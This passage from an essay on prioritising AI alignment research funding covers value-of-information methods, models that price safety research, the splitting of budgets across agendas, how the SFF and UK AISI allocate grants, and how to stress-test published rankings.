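The closest thing to this for AI risk is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and asked each which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The events form a tree, in which each one makes the next more or less likely. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view.

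Each question's score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. A question about an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. The highest-scoring question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond ineffectively, scored 6.34 per cent. Among popular questions on forecasting websites, the highest-scoring was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, at 0.28 per cent. For questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones.

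Only eight forecasters took part. They had to estimate tiny probabilities, which is hard, and they made some forecasts in under a minute. The experts also tended to value questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did, so the scores depend on who makes the forecasts.

McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures changes in belief and involves no decision. A test can therefore reduce uncertainty and still have no value for a decision. Whether a failure costs 100 or 1,000, the test of the monitor removes about 40 per cent of the company's uncertainty by their measure, but its value to the company's decision is 7.8 in one case and zero in the other. A funder could use conditional trees to find out what people disagree about, but would then have to ask which choices depend on the answer.

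### Research that produces a new technique

Much alignment research aims to create something new instead of answering a question. Its expected value is

chance of success × chance of use, if it succeeds × average benefit, if somebody uses it

The product is correct here because it follows from the rules of probability, and every factor is on a ratio scale if the benefit is a reduction in harm.

It holds under three conditions. A project that fails, or that nobody uses, must be worth nothing. Each factor must take the earlier ones as given, because the techniques that succeed may not be the ones that companies want. And the benefit must be the improvement over what the company would otherwise have done. (For a project that others have already funded, the first factor should be the *increase* in the chance of success that the new money buys.)

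Suppose a project has a 25 per cent chance of cutting the cost of human checks from 20 to 5, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would adopt the cheaper checks. The project is worth 0.25 × 0.6 × 15 = 2.25. The same formula works for the test of the monitor, with its EVSI in place of the benefit. If researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finishing the test and the company has a 50 per cent chance of acting on it, the test is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.8, or about 3.5. A funder can therefore rank a test and a technique together, and here the test ranks higher if both cost the same.

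The ranking can change once either project succeeds. If human checks cost only 5, the test becomes worthless, because the company will prefer the checks even after a silent test, when relying on the monitor would still cost 8.7.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The chance of success is often the hardest factor to estimate. Cotton-Barratt's rule that the next dollar's chance of success is proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is the money spent so far, comes from a simple model in which every order of magnitude of cost is equally likely, up to some limit *y*. If researchers have spent *z* and have not succeeded, they can rule out every cost below *z*. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is then

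1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

If the limit is $10 billion, another $1 million has about a 1.4 per cent chance of solving the problem after $10 million has been spent without success, and about a 0.04 per cent chance after $1 billion. Spending has risen a hundredfold but the chance has fallen only about 33-fold, because the failures have ruled out the cheap solutions and, under the model's assumptions, one exists below $10 billion. Cotton-Barratt also gives a version with no upper limit, in which the chance falls the full hundredfold.

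The model is inaccurate when people know more about a project than it assumes. For example, a project may include a long, predictable stretch of work, so there is almost no chance that early spending will be enough to finish it. There may also be a slow but certain method, which limits how much the project can cost.

Cotton-Barratt then asks when a sole funder should stop adding money, given that it could invest the money for a year and fund the research later. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, *k* is the constant in the rule and *i* is the interest rate, the two options are equally good when total spending is *kB*/*i*. With *k* at 1/15 and interest at 3 per cent, that is about 2.2 times the yearly benefit, so a solution worth $1 billion a year would justify total spending of about $2.2 billion. When there are other funders, solving the problem also frees the money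 they would have spent on it. Cotton-Barratt expects this to change the answer by no more than a factor of two in most cases worth funding.

A failed project also provides information, but the failure may mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. A bad approach gives a funder reason to back a different agenda on the same problem, while a hard problem gives them reason to leave it alone. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this uncertainty for someone who divides effort between pursuing existing approaches and thinking of new ones.

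### Models that put a price on alignment research

Economists who have tried to calculate what alignment research is worth have mostly valued the field as a whole, which doesn't help a funder choose between agendas. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most scenarios it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that society spends far too little.

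Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research. At the start, the company uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. That chance falls to 51 per cent if customers give up about two months' worth of services over the 18 months in which AI becomes extremely capable, and the company spends most of the extra safety effort early. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Gan describes these figures as the results of a scenario built on risk judgements, not as estimates. This model also treats safety research as a single quantity.

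In 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities released a model that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations. One default project is an AI alignment "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $28 billion. It is assumed to have a 97.3 per cent chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 30 per cent chance of making things worse. A commenter who ran the defaults got about 1,600 years of healthy life per $1,000 for the megaproject and 1,700 for a small alignment project, compared with 21 for GiveWell's funding bar. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, replied that people should put very little trust in the default inputs.

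Rethink Priorities' model has a separate module for research that informs other spending, with a method close to a value-of-information calculation. The module estimates the value of research as the money it redirects, times the gain in effectiveness, times the chance that researchers find an improvement and somebody adopts it, minus the good that the research budget would have done elsewhere. But it covers only global health and animal welfare, and the alignment projects are in the part of the model for direct interventions.

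*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates the value of one extra researcher. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, multiplied five factors: a 0.75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 5 per cent cut in risk for each doubling of research effort, the share of the field's work that one graduate would do, a 30 per cent allowance for the chance that somebody equally good would have taken the job, and 90 billion people at stake. The result was equivalent to giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. Hazem could not find a measurement of the 5 per cent or the 30 per cent.

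One model does compare two directions of research. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* finds that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on getting AI to care about animals as on alignment in general, with a 90 per cent range from 0.22 to 5.1. The result is very nearly a product of four inputs:

- solving the animal problem costs 3 to 30 times less;
- each dollar spent on it now has 1 to 10 times its direct effect, because it attracts other people to the field;
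- the chance that somebody solves alignment at all is 12 per cent;
- the chance that an aligned AI would otherwise be bad for animals is 30 per cent.

If the two ranges have the usual skewed (lognormal) shape, their averages are about 12 and 4, and 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3 is about 1.7. Every factor in this multiplicative score is on a ratio scale, so recoding can't change the result, but a different guess can. Counting only the benefit to animals, the animal research comes out ahead by 2.7 to 1, but if early money attracts nobody, general alignment comes out ahead by 1.5 to 1.

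The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs training and events for AI researchers, measures its programmes in "quality-adjusted research years". This unit avoids guesses about catastrophe, but it leaves out what the research would change. A year on a useless agenda therefore counts as much as a year on a good one unless somebody adjusts for the difference. The Center intends its models to support decisions, not determine them.

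### Invented inputs and missing decisions

The obvious complaint is that people make up the inputs. Hazem, for example, attributed the model's 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. About six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25 per cent. Using 25 per cent and leaving the other inputs unchanged would multiply the answer by about 33, to roughly $170 million a year. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the wrong figure came from.

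But the forecaster could correct the mistake only because Hazem had stated a number and a source. Other commenters pointed out that the model had no input for the chance that safety research does harm. Somebody still has to check visible assumptions, though, and most spreadsheets are never read by a forecaster from Samotsvety.

A funder also doesn't need every input to be accurate. In the first version of the monitor case, suppose the test costs 4. It is worth buying if the monitor's chance of failure is between about 9 and 41 per cent, so two people who put that chance at 15 and 35 per cent would both buy it. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) recommends using the value of information to find the inputs that matter. An input has a high value if learning it could change the decision, and none if it couldn't, however uncertain it is.

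Gan's model shows how much this can help. Its answer to whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety depends on how that power is divided now, and is the same whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 or 25 per cent. Taking computing power from capability research becomes the better choice once that research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. One company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Company accounts would therefore do more to settle the question than another survey on the chance of catastrophe.

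False precision is harder to deal with. In Rethink Priorities' model, much of the expected value comes from rare combinations of extreme inputs. When users include the distant future, the average for a project that reduces existential risk can be positive in one run and negative in the next, and it stabilises only after billions of draws. One commenter thought that the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. More draws would make the average stable, but they can't show whether the extreme inputs were reasonable, so a ranking that depends on those inputs is no more reliable than one that depends on the numbers beside the boxes. Rethink Priorities itself warns that a probability distribution can give false confidence when people have chosen it more or less arbitrarily.

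Models of this kind also undervalue research when they leave out decisions. The test of the monitor is worth 7.8 to one company. If five others face the same choice, it is worth six times as much, and a regulator might use it too. Work on the theory of agents may inform choices nobody has thought of yet, and an analyst who can't name any will record a value of zero. The rule in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* handles this sensibly by letting a funder support research for another reason if they write the reason down.

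Finally, modelling takes time. McCaslin and colleagues call their method labour-intensive and suggest reserving it for especially valuable topics. A foundation with 50 agendas can't model each one this way, but it can start with the value of perfect information, which requires only the options, their costs and the chance of each outcome. In the monitor case, a funder who cares only about this company's decision can turn down any study that costs more than 14 without estimating an error rate.

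## From a ranking to a funding decision

A foundation choosing among 50 agendas rarely has to rank them all. If it can fund ten, it doesn't need to know which agenda is 30th and which is 31st, or the order within the ten if each gets all it asked for. It only needs a statement that settles its decision, and some statements take much less work to establish than others.

| Decision | Statement the funder needs | Methods that can supply it | Time and data |
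|---|---|---|---|
| Screen out weak agendas | This agenda is below a fixed bar | Sorting against written profiles; the value of perfect information as an upper limit; a rough estimate of good done per dollar | One form or a short calculation per agenda |
| Choose one agenda | Nothing else on the list is better | Dominance, then a value function with varied weights; a model of each finalist | Ratings for every agenda, and some days' work on the finalists |
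| Divide a budget | The next dollar does this much good in each agenda, at each level of spending | Estimates of how returns fall as spending rises | A curve for each agenda, a forecast of what others will spend, and often months |

A funder can apply a bar, meaning a minimum benefit per dollar, to one agenda without looking at the others. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's bar for global health, which is $1,000 of benefit, measured in the foundation's own unit, for every dollar it spends. A member of the foundation's staff used this bar to work out that it should pay up to $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing the Jones Act, an American shipping law, ten years early. He didn't have to compare the Jones Act with malaria, but he did have to estimate the benefit of repeal in the foundation's unit.

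When one agenda beats another on every factor, a student choosing a single topic loses nothing by dropping the dominated one. But a foundation with money for both would be wrong to drop it for that reason, because it may still be far above the foundation's funding bar.

If the officer is choosing only one agenda, she can stop refining the ranking once the remaining uncertainty can't change which agenda comes first. With her value function, A came first whenever tractability had less than about 44 per cent of the weight. If she is sure the weight is below that, she doesn't have to decide whether it is 20 or 40 per cent, or whether B or C comes second.

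### Dividing $8 million

Suppose the officer has $8 million a year for agendas A and C. By her earlier estimates, doubling the spending on A removes 0.005 percentage points of extinction risk, and doubling the spending on C removes 0.01. So C is worth twice as much per proportional increase. If returns are logarithmic, each further doubling achieves as much as the last. When others already spend *s* on an agenda that is worth *v* per doubling, a grant of *x* removes

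*v* × log₂((*s* + *x*)/*s*)

percentage points of risk. To begin with, let others spend $2 million on each agenda, so that the next dollar does twice as much good in C.

| Grant to A | Grant to C | Percentage points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 million | 0.0232 |
| $2 million | $6 million | 0.0250 |
| $4 million | $4 million | 0.0238 |
| $8 million | $0 | 0.0116 |

Giving everything to the top-ranked agenda does worse than the best split, and slightly worse than dividing the money equally. The next dollar does good in proportion to *v*/(*s* + *x*), so it does less in C as C's funding grows. Once C has $4 million in total, the next dollar does as much good in A as in C. From then on, the officer should keep C's total at twice A's.

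With a budget of $2 million or less, she would never reach that point and should give it all to C. A small donor therefore needs only the top of a ranking, while a large one also needs to know how quickly returns fall.

Splitting also protects her against a bad estimate. If C is really worth no more per doubling than A, the $2 million and $6 million grants achieve about 5 per cent less than the best split, while giving everything to C achieves 27 per cent less.

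By her own figures, though, others spend $20 million a year on C, not $2 million.

| Others' spending on C | Best grant to A | Best grant to C | Risk removed by the best split | Risk removed by giving all to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | $6 million | 0.0250 | 0.0232 |
| $5 million | $3 million | $5 million | 0.0166 | 0.0138 |
| $20 million | $8 million | $0 | 0.0116 | 0.0049 |

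In the last row, A gets the whole budget, and C would get money only if the budget exceeded $8 million. The two research programmes are the same in every row.

The officer could reach the same grants by setting a bar, the lowest rate of risk reduction per dollar that she will fund. In the first row, the best split leaves both agendas at a point where more money would remove about 0.0018 points of risk per $1 million. If she funds each agenda until its rate falls to 0.0018, she spends exactly $8 million without ranking the agendas. It is hard to find the bar that uses up the budget, and she would have to lower it if her budget grew.

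Other donors may also change their spending in response to the officer's. Lightcone Commons, a platform for donors that has just finished its first round, explains on its website, *The commons without the tragedy*, that each donor would like to be the last to fund a good project. If others pay for it, that donor has more left for causes only they care about. On the platform, donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If the officer is giving $8 million and another donor $24 million, the officer pays $250,000 of a $1 million project and the other donor pays $750,000.

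Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to research. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that several of the main safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. If a crash cut others' spending on C from $20 million to $5 million, the officer's best split would move from the bottom row of the table to the middle one.

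### Agendas that succeed or fail together

So far, the value of a grant to A hasn't depended on what happens to C. Here are three more invented agendas, each of which might produce a safeguard against sabotage by AI agents. J and K each have a 50 per cent chance of working, but both assume that a model's written reasoning reveals its plans, so either both work or neither does. L has a 40 per cent chance and doesn't rely on that assumption.

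| Agendas funded | Chance that at least one works | Chance that both work |
|---|---|---|
| J and K | 50% | 50% |
| J and L | 70% | 20% |

If the safeguards are substitutes, so that one is enough, the officer should fund J and L, even though L has the lowest chance of success of the three. If they are complements, so that a company needs both, she should fund J and K, because it then helps that those two fail together. L's chance of success is 40 per cent either way, so she can't tell which pair to fund from a score that describes L alone.

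Asking about every pair soon becomes impractical, since ten agendas form 45 pairs. It takes less work to ask the raters which single assumption, if false, would make each agenda fail, and then check whether most of the money would go to agendas that depend on the same assumption.

Funders sometimes ask applicants to handle this problem. In *Apply for funding*, Lightcone Commons asks organisations with several projects to submit only ones that could all go ahead together. Otherwise, two donors could fund projects that can't both go ahead. This prevents clashes between one organisation's projects, but two organisations can still propose the same work or rely on the same doubtful assumption.

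### What alignment funders do

One funder does ask its advisers for curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve "recommenders" advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his grants. Each recommender specified a marginal utility function for every application, giving the value of the next dollar at each level of funding, and revised these functions while talking with the others. Tallinn specified similar functions for deferring to each recommender. Software used both sets of functions to simulate how the money would be spent if he delegated different amounts to different recommenders. He could then adjust the final grants.

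The round ended with recommendations of $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million that the Fund had expected. Recommenders worked in three tracks (main, freedom and fairness), and those in different tracks often had different priorities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on alignment since the 2000s, got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the freedom track. The software also created a thirteenth, synthetic recommender by averaging everybody's functions, which gave the institute nothing but supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, another research organisation. A zero doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion, since one track may have had better uses for its money once another was paying. But the process clearly lets a few enthusiasts fund something that a ranking by average score might leave out.

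Its weak point is the estimate of where each curve reaches zero. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar is equally valuable at two organisations, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000 for one and $400,000 for the other. If there is $300,000 to give, the first gets $100,000 and the second gets $200,000. An applicant can therefore get a larger grant by convincing people that it has more room for funding, even if nobody thinks better of its work. Lightcone Commons, whose developers helped to build the S-process software, warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch aggressively and that their room for funding is often very hard to judge.

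The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the amount each track recommended for each organisation and the names of nine of the twelve recommenders. It did not publish the curves or how much Tallinn deferred to each recommender, so outsiders can't rerun the allocation with different assumptions.

This method is also slow. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a round of six to eight months, with grants of $20 million to $40 million. The Fund screens applications before recommenders evaluate them. An applicant needs a "speculation grant" to be sure of consideration. This is an advance that one of a group of trusted individuals can approve. In past rounds, more than 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated had one.

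The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose projects in stages, without asking for curves. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants. The programme has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and planned a further round.

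These decisions only required separating proposals to fund from proposals to reject, in two rounds. About seven in eight applications failed the first, more severe round. Grant reviewers disagree most about strong proposals, so different assessors might well have produced a noticeably different shortlist. UK AISI published the five criteria and the winners but no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close the 102nd application came.

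UK AISI doesn't rank research areas either. Its *Our priority research areas* arranges questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It warns readers not to treat longer entries as more important, because much of the difference in length reflects what the institute and its collaborators happen to have worked on.

Coefficient Giving, which sorted research areas into three classes for its 2025 call for proposals, also uses importance, neglectedness and tractability by name. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises fellowships with the foundation's technical safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Fellows might interview outside experts and then write up the three factors for a project that the team could start itself. MATS lists this task separately from processing unsolicited proposals, so the factors seem to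 help the team decide what to look for before anyone applies. The advertisement includes no example of a write-up and no mention of scores or multiplication.

### A researcher who gave reasons instead of scores

In 2025 Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to survey work on AI safety and find neglected projects. He had three months, and he narrowed the field to two areas instead of scoring all of it: advocacy about extinction risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He then picked four projects, including drafting legislation and talking to policymakers, and listed them in no particular order.

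Dickens passed over technical research, including alignment, mainly because it gets much more money than policy work. He added that many funders already look for neglected technical directions and that he was not well placed to find them himself. He admitted he had not seriously tried to measure the spending. He also doubted he would have recommended any alignment project if he had looked, so his report is no evidence about which alignment agenda is best.

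His case for the animal work is close to a multiplicative score. He supposes a 20 per cent chance that an AI aligned with humans would still be bad for animals, and notes that the work gets far less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the money already invested, the next dollar does more good there than in AI safety. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts animals' share of AI safety resources below 5 per cent, which would make the advantage at least fourfold.

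That calculation assumes that a bad outcome for animals is comparable to the outcomes other safety work tries to prevent, and equally easy to avert. Even if both assumptions hold, they wouldn't necessarily justify giving animals all the new money. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the funding for animals is worth a fifth as much as doubling the funding for other safety work, animals should end up with about a sixth of the total. Dickens calls his argument extremely basic, but a reader can see which step to dispute.

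### How to report a ranking

People who publish a ranking can't control how readers use it. Stevens (2023), in *Composite environmental indices*, describes how a director of two dairy industry bodies in New Zealand used the country's high place in a prosperity index to argue that its farms did less environmental damage than those elsewhere. The environmental part of that index included surveys of how satisfied people were with their water. Ranks can also change a lot with the choice of weights. In a study that Stevens cites, different weights would have moved 67 countries by at least 30 places in the Environmental Performance Index, and 37 of them by at least 50.

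Anyone with a spreadsheet can test a ranking of agendas before publishing it:

1. State the decision, the date and the scales. For each factor, write down what zero means and whether twice the number means twice as much. If it doesn't, say so beside the ranking.
2. Recode the answers. Recalculate the ranking with every set of numbers that fits the wording of the form, including ones with a different zero or uneven steps.
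3. Resample the raters. Draw the same number of people at random from the original group, allowing repeats, and recalculate. Do this a thousand times or so. Draw whole people, not separate answers, so that an enthusiast's ratings stay together. If an agenda has three raters who all gave the same answer, every draw will give the same average, so add an imaginary rater who disagrees or leave the agenda unranked.
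4. Vary the weights, or the exponents if the score is a product.
5. Make these changes in combination and publish the results of all the runs. Put two agendas in different tiers only if one beats the other in nearly all of them, perhaps 95 per cent. Otherwise, report the share of runs in which each agenda comes first.

Publishing the individual answers without names would let readers do the same. For the 2025 survey of 105 research areas, readers have to work out rough error ranges from variances instead.

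The officer has only her own ratings of A, B and C, so she skips the third step. She tries four positions for the true zero, ranging from the bottom box to two steps below it, and three exponents for tractability. The table shows which agenda has the highest product in each of the twelve runs.

| Exponent on tractability | Zero at the bottom box | Half a step below | One step below (the 1-to-5 form) | Two steps below |
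|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | A | A | A |
| 1 | B | B | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |

A comes first in six runs, C in four and B in two. These shares depend on which runs she included, so they aren't probabilities that each agenda is best. If she decides that squaring tractability makes no sense and deletes the bottom row, C never comes first. She should publish the list of runs with the shares.

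She should also publish how often each agenda ranks last. B ranks first least often, but it is the only one of the three that never ranks last.
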